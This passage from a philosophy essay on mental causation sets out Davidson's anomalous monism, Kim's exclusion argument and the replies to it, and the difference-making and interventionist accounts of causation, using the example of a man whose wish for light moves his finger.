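List and Pivato's own example depends on a mix of this kind. The physical state is a number $s$ between 0 and 1. At each step, $s$ becomes $2s$ if it is at most ½, and $2 - 2s$ if it is greater. The higher-level state is $A$ if $s$ is at most ½ and $B$ if it is greater. If the system starts at 1/7, it goes to 2/7, 4/7, 6/7 and back to 2/7, so the higher-level sequence is $A, A, B, B, A$. The physical process is deterministic, but every sequence of $A$'s and $B$'s is possible, so the earlier letters never determine the next one. List and Pivato argue that the higher level can have objective chances of ½,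 like a fair coin.

This system isn't lumpable, because numbers up to ¼ are followed by $A$ and numbers between ¼ and ½ by $B$. The chance of ½ comes from assuming that the starting numbers are spread evenly. List and Pivato concede that other chances would fit the same set of possible records, but prefer ½ because it treats $A$ and $B$ alike.

Defenders of such chances deny that they only reflect our ignorance of $s$. They argue that the probability would remain ½ even for someone who knew the entire higher-level record, and that bringing in $s$ mixes two levels of description. David Kinney objects that an influential argument for chances of this kind depends on a particular way of relating coarse events to fine ones, and he proposes an alternative that blocks the argument. For psychology, it matters more that a law of this type needs a stable spread of realisers, whether or not we call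 its probabilities objective.

### Whether psychology has laws of its own

Zenon Pylyshyn gave an example of a psychological regularity. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car crash, runs to a phone and dials 9 and then 1. He will almost certainly dial 1 again. We can predict this from what he saw, what he knows about emergency numbers and what he intends. People learn the number in many ways and reach for the phone with many different movements, and there may be no physiological description that covers every case. So, for this prediction, people who share the relevant beliefs and intentions behave much alike, whatever physical states realise those beliefs and intentions.

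But people with the same beliefs and desires do not behave exactly alike. Suppose that two pedestrians share the same beliefs and desires, but one has a blood clot that is about to reach his brain. He is less likely to finish the call, yet the clot makes no difference to what he believes or wants, so it is not part of any psychological description. Lumpability fails here in the same way as when $b$ led to $N$ with probability 0.5. Fatigue, drink and small differences in how people store memories presumably cause many milder failures, so real psychology is very unlikely to be exactly lumpable.

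Kim also denies that psychology has strict laws, and one of his reasons is multiple realisation. If the realisers of a belief have nothing physical in common, it is unclear why we should expect the next one to behave like the last. Functionalism partly answers this by grouping physical states by what they lead to, so a state that led to quite different behaviour would not realise the same belief. But a definition cannot ensure that anything in people's heads meets it. Brains contain states that play the required roles fairly reliably, though they might not have.

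Liu and Zhang's measure of approximate fit lets us say what "fairly reliably" means. It is the largest difference between the results of sorting last and sorting first. In the altered example, the best single probability for moving from $M$ to $N$ is 0.65, halfway between 0.8 and 0.5, so the largest error in predicting one step is 0.15. If $b$ had led to $N$ with probability 0.79, the largest error would have been 0.005, and we could ignore the difference between $a$ and $b$ for most purposes.

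A coarse-graining needs more than a small error to be useful. If we put every physical state into a single group, the higher level is perfectly lawful but uninformative. Liu and Zhang therefore also require a coarse description to improve on the detailed one in some chosen respect, and they admit that the choice affects which descriptions qualify. James Crutchfield's *computational mechanics*, one of the theories they compare, groups together all past histories that lead to the same predictions about the future. This can reduce how much one has to remember without making the predictions worse. Applied to people, it might yield groups that correspond to beliefs and desires, or groups for which we have no words.

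Psychology's laws are therefore probably approximate, with exceptions that only a physical description can explain. Harold Kincaid, who defends laws in the social sciences, points out that natural scientists also rely on laws that hold only if nothing interferes, and have ways of dealing with the exceptions. The exceptions also don't undermine the claim that the man's wish moved his finger, because the strict law that Davidson's account requires can be physical.

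## The argument that physical causes leave mental ones nothing to do

Davidson called his position *anomalous monism* because he took mental events to be physical events (monism) and thought that no strict laws cover events described as mental (anomalous). Critics replied that, on this view, the man's wish moves his finger only because of the wish's physical properties, so its being a wish for light makes no difference. Kim later developed this objection into an argument that also applies to many other physicalists.

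### Anomalous monism

Davidson's three principles seem to conflict. Suppose the man's wish moves his finger (the principle of causal interaction) and a strict law covers every cause and its effect (the principle of the nomological character of causality). Then it seems some strict law must link wishes to movements, but according to the anomalism of the mental, there are no such laws. Davidson resolves the conflict in *Mental Events* by distinguishing events from their descriptions. One event causes another however we describe them, but a law is a statement and covers events only under some descriptions. The law that covers the wish must therefore describe it in non-mental terms. Davidson takes these terms to be physical, so he counts the wish as a physical event. His argument applies only to mental events that have physical causes or effects, and he does not try to show that all mental events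 do.

Moving from "not in mental terms" to "in physical terms" needs support, because the law might belong to biology, or to a science of something non-physical. Davidson expected physics to provide a closed theory covering every physical event, whereas he thought psychology could not be closed because too many things outside the mind affect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* points out that he seems to need the completeness of the physical for this step. Davidson meant to show that the wish is physical without waiting for empirical discoveries, but if he has to assume completeness, he relies on whatever evidence there is for it.

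Davidson supports the anomalism of the mental partly by describing how attempts to define beliefs in terms of behaviour fail. Suppose we say that a man believes there is life on Mars if he makes the sound "yes" when he hears the sound "Is there life on Mars?" This works only if he understands English, notices the question and means to answer it. Each of these added conditions is itself mental, and Davidson thinks we would always need more.

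Davidson draws a similar contrast between two kinds of rough generalisation. He calls "Struck matches light" *homonomic* because we can state its exceptions, such as damp or a lack of oxygen, in the language of physics. He calls "People who want light flip switches" *heteronomic* because to state all its exceptions we would have to leave psychology and talk about such things as blood clots. Heteronomic generalisations are still useful, because they give us reason to think that some strict law is at work, even if we cannot say which.

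### Causing something because of a property

If the only strict law that covers the wish is physical, then the wish seems to have its effects only because of its physical properties. In Fred Dretske's example, a soprano sings a high note and shatters a glass. The sound may have a meaning, but the glass breaks because of the sound's acoustic properties and would still have broken if the sound had meant something else. Ted Honderich, one of Davidson's early critics, used the example of two green French pears that move the pointer on a scale because of their weight, not because they are green or French. The critics argue that the wish causes the movement, but that its being a wish for light is as irrelevant as the pears' being French.

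Davidson replied in his 1993 paper "Thinking Causes" by denying that events cause things in virtue of their properties. On his view, an event causes what it does however we describe it, and "mental" and "physical" are two ways of describing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Davidson did not believe in properties as his critics understood them. For him, asking whether the wish moved the finger as a mental event or as a physical one makes no more sense than asking whether it moved the finger as described in English or in German.

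Kim, Ernest Sosa and Brian McLaughlin replied that this misses the point. They accepted that mental events cause physical events, but asked whether an event's being mental is relevant to what it causes. This question does not assume that causation depends on how we describe things. They seem to be right that it makes sense. Pears on a scale move the pointer because of their weight and may catch a customer's eye because of their colour. Someone who does not believe in properties still needs a way to express this difference. We can then ask whether "wanting light" is relevant to the finger's movement in the way that "weighing two pounds" is relevant to the pointer's.

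Davidson's other, more conciliatory answer was that mental descriptions figure in laws that have exceptions. Fodor had developed this idea in 1989. For example, other things being equal, someone who wants something, believes he can get it by a certain action, and judges that action to be best will perform it. Fodor argued that when other things *are* equal, the mental properties are enough for the action, and that nobody could reasonably ask for more. Fodor, Louise Antony and Kim all doubted that Davidson could accept this account. Another difficulty is that such a law might hold only because each wish has a physical realiser that moves the finger, in which case the wish would always be present but would not help cause the movement.

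### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim turned the suspicion of freeloading into an argument that does not depend on Davidson's views about laws. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, finds rough versions of it among the identity theorists of the 1950s and 1960s. Norman Malcolm usually gets the credit for the first full version, in 1968, which he used to argue that reasons are not causes. Kim used it against *nonreductive physicalism*, the view that mental properties depend on physical properties but are not identical to any of them. Its premises in his 2005 book, *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, are roughly these:

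- *Supervenience*: whenever someone has a mental property, he has some physical property that guarantees it.
- *Completeness*: a physical event that has a cause at a certain time has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
- *Distinctness*: no mental property is a physical property.
- *No overdetermination*: mental and physical causes do not systematically overdetermine their effects.
- *Exclusion*: no event has more than one sufficient cause at a given time, unless it is genuinely overdetermined.

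Suppose that the man's wish for light, $M$, causes his decision to flip the switch, $M^*$. Let $P^*$ be the physical state on which the decision depends. The first stage of the argument leads from mental causation to physical effects:

1. $M$ causes $M^*$.
2. $P^*$ guarantees $M^*$ (supervenience).
3. So $M$ can cause $M^*$ only by causing $P^*$.

The second stage removes $M$ as a cause of $P^*$:

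4. $P^*$ has a sufficient physical cause, $P$, at the time of $M$ (completeness).
5. $M$ is not $P$ (distinctness).
6. $M$ and $P$ do not overdetermine $P^*$ (no overdetermination).
7. So $M$ and $P$ are not both causes of $P^*$ (exclusion).
8. $P$ is a cause of $P^*$, so $M$ is not.
9. So $M$ does not cause $M^*$.

The wish could have been any mental state, so Kim concludes that a nonreductive physicalist must say mental states cause nothing. The man's wish doesn't produce his decision, and the second stage alone shows that it doesn't move his finger either. Kim's premises resemble those of Papineau's argument against souls, but Kim directs them at people who already accept that the mental depends on the physical.

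Kim offered two versions of the second stage. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri point out in *The "Supervenience Argument"* that in one of them, $P$ is the physical state on which the wish depends. Kim reasons that $P$ is enough for the wish and the wish is enough for $P^*$, so $P$ must also count as a cause of $P^*$. This version does not need completeness, so a nonreductive physicalist who gave up completeness to save mental causation would still have to answer it.

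### The first stage

Kim supports the claim that the wish must cause $P^*$ with the example of a lump of bronze. The bronze's present microscopic structure is enough to make it yellow now, whatever happened earlier. We could also explain its colour by saying that it was yellow a moment ago and nothing has changed it, but Kim thinks the structure makes the earlier colour look irrelevant, unless that colour helped bring about the present structure. Similarly, he argues, nobody can make a painting more beautiful without changing the paint. By the same reasoning, if $P^*$ is enough for the man's decision, his earlier wish can matter to the decision only by helping to produce $P^*$.

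Kim calls this conflict between dependence and earlier causes "Edwards' dictum", after the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards. Edwards thought that God creates the whole world afresh at every moment, which would leave earlier things nothing to cause. Campbell (2015), in *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, objects that Edwards' case differs from Kim's. God's creative act and an earlier state of the world are both supposed to be causes, so they can compete. The bronze's structure does not *cause* its colour, any more than $P^*$ causes the decision. Kim says he relies on the reader to see the tension, and Campbell finds no principle of Kim's that supports the step from that tension to downward causation.

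Campbell seems right that the bronze example does not establish a general rule. If yellow bronze stays yellow, its earlier colour and its present structure explain different things about it. But Campbell admits that this objection cannot help nonreductive physicalists, because they already think that wishes move fingers, and a finger's movement is physical. The second stage therefore applies to them directly. The objection could still protect causation among mental states, or among the states that another science studies, if those states caused only one another.

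Marras and Yli-Vakkuri object instead to an assumption about events that Kim does not list among his premises. Kim thinks of an event as something's having a property at a time. On this view, the man's having $M$ and his having $P$ are different events if $M$ and $P$ are different properties. But Davidson and many other nonreductive physicalists hold that a single event has both properties. If they are right, the wish and the neural event are a single cause, and exclusion does not apply. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri conclude that Kim begs the question.

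This complaint is fair against the argument as Kim states it, but he can restate the argument in terms of properties. Even if there is only one event, we can ask whether it moved the finger because it was a wish for light or because it was a certain burst of neural activity. If its neural properties were enough to cause the movement, its mental property still seems to contribute nothing.

### Two causes without a coincidence

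A nonreductive physicalist could deny supervenience, but this would not help much. The first stage of the argument uses supervenience, but completeness, distinctness, exclusion and no overdetermination are enough to imply that the wish does not move the finger. Without supervenience, the mental would also not depend on the physical as physicalists think it does. Emergentists can deny completeness, but a physicalist cannot easily do so. The remaining premises to deny are exclusion, no overdetermination and distinctness.

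Kim calls exclusion "virtually an analytic truth", meaning almost true by definition. Whether it is depends on what "overdetermined" means. In ordinary cases, such as the man hit by two bullets, the two causes are independent. Kim himself says that the wish and its physical base differ from these cases because the wish depends on the base. Exclusion is then a substantive claim rather than a near-definition, because it implies that an effect cannot have two sufficient causes even when one depends on the other, which nonreductive physicalists deny.

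If "overdetermined" instead means only that an event has more than one sufficient cause, then exclusion is trivial, but it is no longer clear what is wrong with systematic overdetermination. Theodore Sider has asked why philosophers find it so objectionable. If the soul and the brain were independent, it would be an astonishing coincidence if both caused the same movement every time anyone moved. If the brain state guarantees the wish, there is no such coincidence. When Gus steps on Lilian's toe, both Gus and his foot hurt her, and nobody thinks that this is a coincidence or that she has been hurt twice.

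Karen Bennett makes the difference more precise with a test for overdetermination. Two shooters overdetermine a man's death only if he would still have died had either fired without the other. In the case of the wish and its physical base, we can ask what would have happened if the wish had occurred with a different base, or none. But if the base guarantees the wish, the base cannot occur without it, so the claim that the finger would still have moved had the base occurred alone is at best vacuously true. The case therefore does not pass the test, and the physicalist can accept two sufficient causes without accepting the kind of overdetermination that made dualism unattractive. A dualist who thinks the brain could exist without the mind cannot give this answer.

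This reply seems to show that Kim's argument is not a proof. It does not show that the wish does anything, because something that a cause guarantees need not be a cause itself. For example, 2 + 2 must equal 4 whenever the man's neurons fire, but that fact does not move his finger. We still need a reason to count the wish as a cause and not just as something that must accompany one. In later work, Kim held that a cause must produce its effect through something like a transfer of energy, but whether he was right depends on what causation is.

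Some nonreductive physicalists instead say that the mental and physical properties are relevant to different features of the effect. On their view, the neural state explains the precise path of the man's finger, while the wish explains why the movement was a switch-flipping. People can hail a taxi with many different movements, so there is some sense in asking separately why someone hailed one and why his arm took a particular path. But the physical cause seems to settle both. Once it has fixed exactly how the finger moves in these surroundings, the movement is bound to be a switch-flipping. So this proposal also seems to need the claim that two sufficient causes are harmless when they are not independent.

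### Powers within powers, and shades of red

Shoemaker's account of realisation leads to another reply, which Jessica Wilson also defends. Properties give things *causal powers*, as roundness gives a ball the power to roll. Suppose wanting light gives the man the power to reach for a switch, and the neural state that realises this wish gives him the same power and others, such as the power to produce a particular reading on a brain scanner. On the *subset view*, the powers of a mental property are always some of the powers of its realiser. This also allows for multiple realisation, since two neural states could share the powers of wanting light but differ in the rest.

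If this is right, the wish and the neural state that realises it do not compete, just as Gus and his foot do not. The wish even seems to correspond to the foot, because the wish's powers are the part of the neural state's powers that matters here. The finger would move even if the neural state could not affect a scanner. So one might say that the neural state moves the finger because it has the wish's powers.

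The subset view depends on what it means for the two properties to have the *same* power. If the wish and the neural state have separate but matching powers to move the finger, there are again two sufficient causes. If they share a single power, they do not compete, but a critic can ask why we need two properties. Perhaps "wanting light" is only a way of talking about some of what the neural state can do. The nonreductive physicalist can answer that different neural states share these powers, and that a property is the sort of thing different states can share. The disagreement is then about which collections of powers amount to properties, which Kim's argument does not settle.

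Stephen Yablo compares a mental property to being red and its realiser to being scarlet. Philosophers call red a *determinable* and scarlet one of its *determinates*, because being scarlet is a specific way of being red. Suppose a driver stops at a traffic light because it is red. The light is also a specific shade, say scarlet, and its being scarlet is enough to make her stop. It would be absurd to conclude that its being red had nothing to do with her stopping. If being in a certain neural state is a specific way of wanting light, it would be just as absurd to conclude that wanting light had nothing to do with the finger's movement.

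Yablo's example is a good reason to doubt that exclusion holds for properties in general. Whether wishes are another exception depends on how closely their relation to their physical realisers resembles the relation of red to scarlet. Eric Funkhouser objects that determinates of the same determinable differ only in the respects that define it. Scarlet and crimson differ in hue, brightness and saturation, which are also the respects in which something can be more or less red. But two realisers of pain, one in a person and one in an octopus, may differ in their chemistry or in how their neurons connect, and these are not different ways of hurting. His objection seems to show that realisers are not literally determinates.

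The naturalist may not need mental properties to be related to neural ones exactly as red is to scarlet. A traffic light's redness does not compete with its exact shade as a cause, because being scarlet already includes being red. The subset view gives a similar reason for thinking that wishes and neural states do not compete, since it holds that the causal powers of a wish are among those of the neural state that realises it. It does not require the realisers of a mental property to differ only in mental respects. But this reason applies only to mental properties that consist in causal powers. If there is more to a mental property than what it enables its owner to do, that additional part may still have no effects.

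Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit reserve *causal efficacy* for physical properties and grant mental properties only *causal relevance*. By this they mean that a mental property's presence helps explain behaviour because the physical property that realises it produces that behaviour. This view is consistent with every premise of Kim's argument, but Jackson and Pettit may seem to have conceded that the man's wish itself did not move his finger.

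### Denying that the properties are distinct

The remaining premise is that mental and physical causes are distinct. If the man's wish is the same thing as his neural state, there is only one cause, and no second cause to exclude it. The usual reason for thinking they are distinct is multiple realisation, the idea that different physical states can realise the same mental state in different creatures. Lewis replied that each identity holds only for a kind of creature, so pain in humans can be one physical property and pain in another species a different one. On this view, pain in humans is as effective as any other physical property.

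This answer makes it harder to see why psychologists should expect general laws about pain. If there is no single property of being in pain, then a person in pain and an octopus in pain do not share one, although their states may do similar things. The word "pain" would then cover several properties. Two people who want light would also lack a shared property of wanting it, if their brains realise the wish in sufficiently different ways.

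John Heil and David Robb try to identify mental properties with physical ones while keeping a single mental kind that different creatures can share. They distinguish two things philosophers call properties. A *trope* is a particular instance of a property, such as the redness of this tomato, which no other tomato can have, even if it looks identical. A *type* is what all red things share. Heil and Robb hold that tropes have effects, and that multiple realisation only shows that mental types are not physical types. This man's wanting light tonight could then be the same trope as his being in a certain neural state, while he and an octopus still share the type.

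Critics object that we can now ask whether the trope moves the finger because it is mental or because it is physical. Robb thinks this question is a mistake. If the pears moved the pointer because of their weight, no further feature of the weight explains why it did so. This reply resembles Davidson's but is easier to defend, because Heil and Robb accept that events cause things in virtue of their properties. They deny only that properties do so in virtue of something else. Still, their trope belongs to two types, and one may wonder why belonging to the mental type matters to what it does.

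### Biology, geology and the bottom level

Kim's argument applies to more than minds. Suppose that being a heart or a glacier depends on physical properties without being identical to any of them. By the same reasoning, being a heart would play no part in pumping blood, and being a glacier would play no part in carving valleys. Fodor and Lynne Rudder Baker think this supports mental causation. They conclude that Kim's argument must contain a mistake, because we are more confident that glaciers carve valleys than we are of the exclusion principle.

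Kim replies that this objection does not show where the mistake is. He was also more concerned with how mental properties could have effects than with whether they do. If someone offers a proof that a runner can never overtake a tortoise, we can be sure the proof is wrong but still learn something by finding the error. Antony adds that the causal powers we attribute to biology and geology have to fit our best account of how causation works.

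Kim also denied that his argument applies as widely as his critics feared. In his 1998 book, *Mind in a Physical World*, he distinguished properties of the same thing from properties of things of different sizes. A table may have a mass of ten kilograms, but none of its molecules does, so the table can do things that no molecule in it can. A wish and its realiser, however, both belong to the same man, and Kim sees competition between them. He can therefore allow that a glacier's mass and shape have effects of their own.

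Several critics, including Paul Noordhof and Thomas Bontly, think that Kim's distinction fails to confine the argument to mental properties. The table's mass still depends on the masses of its molecules, which together seem to be enough to produce whatever effects the table's mass has. The distinction also does not cover properties such as being a heart, which a biologist may define by what something does and which therefore seem to have realisers, as a wish does.

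Ned Block (2003) considers what would follow if physics had no bottom level, so that particles consisted of smaller particles without end. If the properties at each level lose their causal powers to those at the level below, the powers drain away entirely and nothing causes anything. Physicists do not know whether there is a bottom level, but we do know that some things cause others. Block concludes that something must be wrong with an argument that makes all causation depend on there being a bottom level.

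Kim's main reply is that identities stop causal powers from draining down to lower levels. A table's having a certain mass may just be its having parts with certain masses. If so, there is only one property, and no power has to move. This is a good answer wherever we can find such identities. But suppose that at every level, different arrangements of smaller parts could produce the same property. Then the reason for thinking that wishes are not neural states would also count against identities at every lower level, and the powers would continue to drain down.

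Completeness might also limit the drainage. We have reason to think that physical events taken together have sufficient physical causes, but not that chemical events always have sufficient chemical causes. A radioactive decay can break a chemical bond, for example. So we cannot simply repeat an argument that uses completeness at each level. This limit does not apply to the version in which the rival cause is the state on which the wish depends, because that version does not use completeness. Kim therefore needs the identities if he wants to keep both versions.

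### Functional reduction and its price

Kim concluded that beliefs and desires have effects only if they are reducible to physical properties. He thought that they are reducible, so he accepted that they have effects. His method, *functional reduction*, is to define a property by its causal role, find what plays that role, and explain how it does so. For example, a gene is whatever transmits heritable characteristics from parents to offspring, and biologists found that stretches of DNA do this and worked out how. This leaves no question about what the gene does in addition to the DNA.

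Kim thought intentional states could be treated the same way. If wanting light is just being in a state with a certain causal role, this man's wanting light tonight is just his being in whichever neural state plays that role. His wanting light therefore has exactly the causal powers of that neural state, and it causes his finger to move.

Functional reduction also lets functionalists answer an objection they face even if exclusion is false. If wanting light is *by definition* a state that causes switch-flipping, then "his wanting light caused him to flip the switch" seems to mean only that the cause of the flipping caused the flipping. Davidson answered a similar objection by pointing out that we can describe the same cause in other terms. Functionalists can give this answer if the wish is a neural state, because neuroscientists can describe that state without mentioning switches. The answer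 is harder to give if the wish is a separate property that consists entirely in its causal role.

Kim did not give full definitions of belief and desire. He expected them to be functional because he thought we cannot make sense of creatures who share our physical make-up and behaviour but have no beliefs or desires. This supports the claim that intentional states depend on the physical, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they consist only in their causal roles. If there is more to believing something than playing a causal role, functional reduction leaves that part out.

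Kim thought that the felt qualities of experience cannot be functionally reduced. Two people might both call tomatoes red, and sort them from limes equally well, although tomatoes look to one of them as limes look to the other. If this is possible, how red looks is not a matter of what the experience causes, so a functional reduction has no causal role to start from. Kim accepted that, by his own argument, felt qualities are therefore epiphenomenal. He made an exception for the similarities and differences between them. A driver can respond to a traffic light because red looks different from green to her, and this difference has a causal role even if the particular way each colour looks does not.

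The title *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* reflects this result. Kim thought that physicalism is true of everything except the intrinsic character of felt qualities. This exception is uncomfortable because it implies that the way pain feels has no effect on what people do, or even on what they say about the feeling. When someone sprains an ankle and goes to the freezer for ice, the physical state that plays the role of pain causes her to go, and the way the ankle feels does not.

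Intentional states also raise a difficulty. The man's wish moves his finger, but only because it is this particular neural state. If another person's wish for light is realised by a different kind of physical state, that wish has different causal powers. Kim was prepared to say that both people fall under the *concept* of wanting light without sharing a property of wanting light. A naturalist who accepts this can say that each person's desire causes what that person does, but has to explain why generalisations about people who want light work as well as they do.

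## Causes as difference-makers

Three of the premises in Kim's argument (completeness, exclusion and no overdetermination) are about causes, so their plausibility depends partly on what a cause is. Theories of causation fall into two families. According to *production* theories, a cause passes something on to its effect, as a cue passes momentum to a billiard ball. According to *dependence* theories, an effect depends on its cause, usually in the sense that the effect would not have occurred without the cause. Such a cause is called a *difference-maker*.

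### Passing something on

Kim later held a production theory of causation, which he defended in 2007 by arguing that human agency requires production. As Raatikainen points out, in 1993 Kim instead took a cause to be a condition sufficient for its effect under some law, and elsewhere he claimed that the exclusion argument works on any of the main theories of causation.

If causes are producers, the exclusion argument looks compelling. All the energy and momentum that reach the man's finger come from his neurons, his muscles and other physical things. If his wish for light is distinct from all of these, it supplies none of that energy or momentum.

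But it is hard to determine which transfers matter on a production theory. According to Phil Dowe's version, which Kim found congenial, a causal process is one that carries a conserved quantity such as energy, momentum or charge. Christopher Hitchcock objected that a billiard cue transfers chalk to the ball as well as momentum, but only the momentum affects where the ball goes. The obvious way to tell them apart is to ask where the ball would have gone without the chalk, which is a question about dependence. The same problem arises when a man moves his finger. The energy that bends the finger comes from chemical stores in his muscles, and the nerve signal that releases it supplies hardly any. If we ranked causes by the energy they deliver, the food he had eaten would rank above his neurons as a cause of the movement.

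Raatikainen also objects to the phrase "sufficient cause", which appears in both completeness and exclusion. A condition can be sufficient for something without causing it. In Wesley Salmon's example, John Jones takes birth control pills for a year and does not get pregnant. No man who takes the pills gets pregnant, but they make no difference to whether Jones does. A cause can also be far from sufficient. Untreated syphilis causes paresis, a disease of the brain, in only about one patient in four.

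The exclusion principle is false without the word "sufficient". A short circuit and the oxygen in the room can both cause a house fire, and the fire is not overdetermined, because it would not have started if either had been missing. This does not refute Kim directly, since the short circuit and the oxygen each need the other, whereas his physical cause is supposed to be sufficient on its own. Karen Bennett also doubts that treating causation as dependence rather than production is enough to remove the problem. We still have to show that the wish makes a difference when a neural state that guarantees the movement is also present.

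### The right amount of detail

Yablo's pigeon, Sophie, has learned to peck only at red things. Someone shows her a scarlet triangle, and she pecks. She would still have pecked if the triangle had been crimson, so its being scarlet is more specific than the effect required. Its being coloured is not specific enough, because she would have ignored a blue triangle. Yablo calls its being red *proportional* to her pecking, because it is as specific as the effect required and no more.

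To apply this test to wishes and neural states, we only need to know what would have happened if the wish, or the neural state, had been absent. We don't need to suppose that a neural state is a specific way of wanting light, as scarlet is a specific way of being red. Funkhouser's objection that realisers are not literally like shades therefore does not affect the test.

List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, turn the idea into a definition. A property $F$ makes a difference to an effect $G$ if two conditions hold:

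- *Presence*: in all the nearest possible worlds where $F$ is present, $G$ is present.
- *Absence*: in all the nearest possible worlds where $F$ is absent, $G$ is absent.

The nearest worlds are those that differ least from the actual one. On many accounts, the actual world is nearer to itself than any other world is, so the presence condition holds automatically whenever $F$ and $G$ both occur. List and Menzies instead allow other worlds to count as equally near, which Moore calls "weak centring" in *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory*. Whether the presence condition holds then also depends on what would have happened if $F$ had occurred in a slightly different way.

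Let $M$ be the man's wish for light, $N$ the exact neural state that realises it, and $B$ his flipping the switch. Suppose that $M$ satisfies both conditions. Then $N$ must satisfy the first, because the nearest worlds with $N$ are among the nearest worlds with $M$, and he flips the switch in all of those. Whether $N$ satisfies the second depends on what would have happened without it. If in some nearest world without $N$ a slightly different neural state realises his wish and he still flips the switch, then $N$ is not a difference-maker, and the wish excludes its own realiser. If he does not flip the switch in any of the nearest worlds without $N$, then the wish and the neural state are both difference-makers.

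The wish probably excludes its realiser as a cause here. If one neuron had fired a millisecond later, the man's exact neural state would have been different, but he would still have wanted light and flipped the switch. If he had not wanted light, he would have left the switch alone.

The result is different if the effect is the precise path of his finger. Suppose the late neuron would have made his finger land a tenth of a millimetre further left. If a world with this variation counts as equally near, then in one of the nearest worlds where he wants light, his finger takes a different path. His wish then fails the presence condition, while the exact neural state may satisfy both conditions. In general, a realiser can exclude the mental state as a cause when other, equally near realisers would not have had the same effect.

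List and Menzies conclude that the exclusion principle is contingent. Whether it holds depends on how sensitive the effect is to how the mental state is realised, and where it does hold, the mental state may exclude its physical realiser as a cause. Kim regarded the principle as almost true by definition, so this result is a serious setback for his view if causes are difference-makers.

Lei Zhong and Tuomas Pernu used similar conditions to argue that mental states cause other mental states but not the physical states that realise them. Moore calls this the autonomy view and argues that Edwards' dictum is again a problem for it, because the physical realiser of the later mental state still seems to determine that it occurs. A naturalist need not accept the autonomy view, because the late-neuron example shows only that a wish does not cause a physical effect described in the finest detail.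 The switch closing and the lamp lighting are physical events too, and they would have occurred whichever path his finger took.

### Which alternatives count as nearest

The man's wish excludes his neural state as a cause only if a similar state would have replaced that neural state. Moore notes that Bennett and Jens Harbecke think we should instead imagine removing the state without replacing it. The man would then have had no realiser of the wish, so he would not have had the wish or flipped the switch. On this reading, the neural state makes a difference, but so does the wish, which still meets both conditions. The disagreement is about whether the neural state is also a cause, and the naturalist can accept either answer.

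But if the neural state does not count as a cause, the flipping may seem to lack a physical cause, contrary to completeness. It still has a *sufficient* physical condition, which is what studies of nerve cells support. We could also describe the physical state more broadly, as being in one or another of the neural states that realise the wish. By supervenience, he is in one of these states exactly when he wants light, so this broader state makes a difference whenever the wish does. Someone who thinks that the wish *is* this broader state has no exclusion problem.

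Proportionality also has odd results if we require it of every cause. Suppose that Sophie would also have pecked if someone had tickled her. Then "being shown red or being tickled" fits her pecking better than "being shown red", although nobody tickled her. The requirement also implies that the triangle's being scarlet had nothing to do with her pecking, which is strange. Proportionality seems to be a guide to which cause to mention in an explanation, and may not be a test of which things are causes. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two further objections to their account and develops a rival one from Yablo's work, which casts doubt on their claim that exclusion is false for difference-makers. The two conditions are therefore better evidence that the wish matters than that the neural state does not matter.

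A property can also satisfy both conditions without being a cause. Suppose a man's aluminium ladder touches a power line and he gets a shock. The ladder is opaque as well as conductive. If it had not been opaque, it would presumably have been made of something like clear plastic, and he would have been safe. The ladder's opacity seems to satisfy both conditions, but it had nothing to do with the shock.

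### Interventions

According to James Woodward's *interventionism*, whether the ladder's opacity caused the shock depends on what would happen if someone changed it and nothing else that matters. Some materials are both transparent and conductive, and a ladder made of one would still have given the man a shock, so opacity was not the cause.

The theory relates variables, which are things that can take different values, such as a temperature or whether someone wants light. An intervention on a variable $X$, with respect to a possible effect $Y$, is a change that meets three conditions:

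- It sets the value of $X$ and overrides whatever normally controls $X$.
- It affects $Y$, if it does so at all, only through $X$.
- It does not vary along with other causes of $Y$ that bypass $X$.

Roughly, $X$ causes $Y$ if some possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ while we hold fixed the other variables that do not lie between them. A falling barometer reading precedes a storm but does not cause it, because moving the needle by hand would not bring on a storm. The intervention must be possible, even if nobody is able to carry it out. Woodward defines interventions in causal terms, so he does not claim to explain causation in non-causal terms.

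The man's wish for light seems to make a difference to whether he flips the switch. If someone told him, as he reached for it, that a baby was asleep in the room, he would stop wanting light and leave the switch alone.

Michael Baumgartner objected in 2009 that this could not be an intervention on the wish. The wish cannot change unless its neural base changes, and the base also causes the finger's movement by a route that does not run through the wish. Whatever changes the wish therefore also affects the finger by that route, which violates the second condition. Holding the base fixed would close the route, but then the wish could not change. So no intervention on the wish is possible, and by Woodward's definition the wish causes nothing. Kim would then have a new argument for his conclusion, based on interventionism.

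Woodward answered in 2015 by amending the definition so that an intervention on $X$ may also change any variables on which $X$ supervenes. We don't have to hold those variables fixed when we test what $X$ does. The change in the neural base counts as part of changing the wish, not as a second causal path to the finger's movement. The other requirements are unchanged, so the amended definition still rules out the barometer and the ladder's opacity as causes.

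Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini think it is illegitimate to relax the definition merely to admit causes of this kind. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) agree in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*. They add that if a change in one variable always comes with a change in the other, intervention alone cannot distinguish a cause from another aspect of the same change. Their example is an EEG signal and the neural spikes it summarises.

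Many ordinary causes need the same amendment, so it is not an ad hoc exception for minds. Total cholesterol, for example, is the sum of several kinds. Nobody can change the total while holding every kind fixed, but it would be absurd to conclude from this alone that the total affects nothing. Holding other variables fixed is meant to rule out an independent factor that could explain the result, as air pressure explains both the barometer's fall and the storm. Air pressure is independent of the barometer's reading because it can change while the needle is stuck. The neural base cannot occur without the wish, so it is not an independent factor in this sense.

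A dualist who thinks that only a law of nature connects wishes with brain states cannot claim the same exemption, because he has to allow that the brain state could have occurred without the wish. The same point applies to Bennett's test for overdetermination.

Cholesterol also shows where the amended definition stops being useful. If the total rises because of one kind of cholesterol, the risk of heart disease goes up. If it rises because of another kind, the risk may not go up. Raising the total therefore has no single effect. The definition applies clearly only when different ways of changing the higher-level variable have much the same effect. List and Menzies require the same condition for the wish to exclude its realiser. Whether wishes meet this condition is an empirical question.

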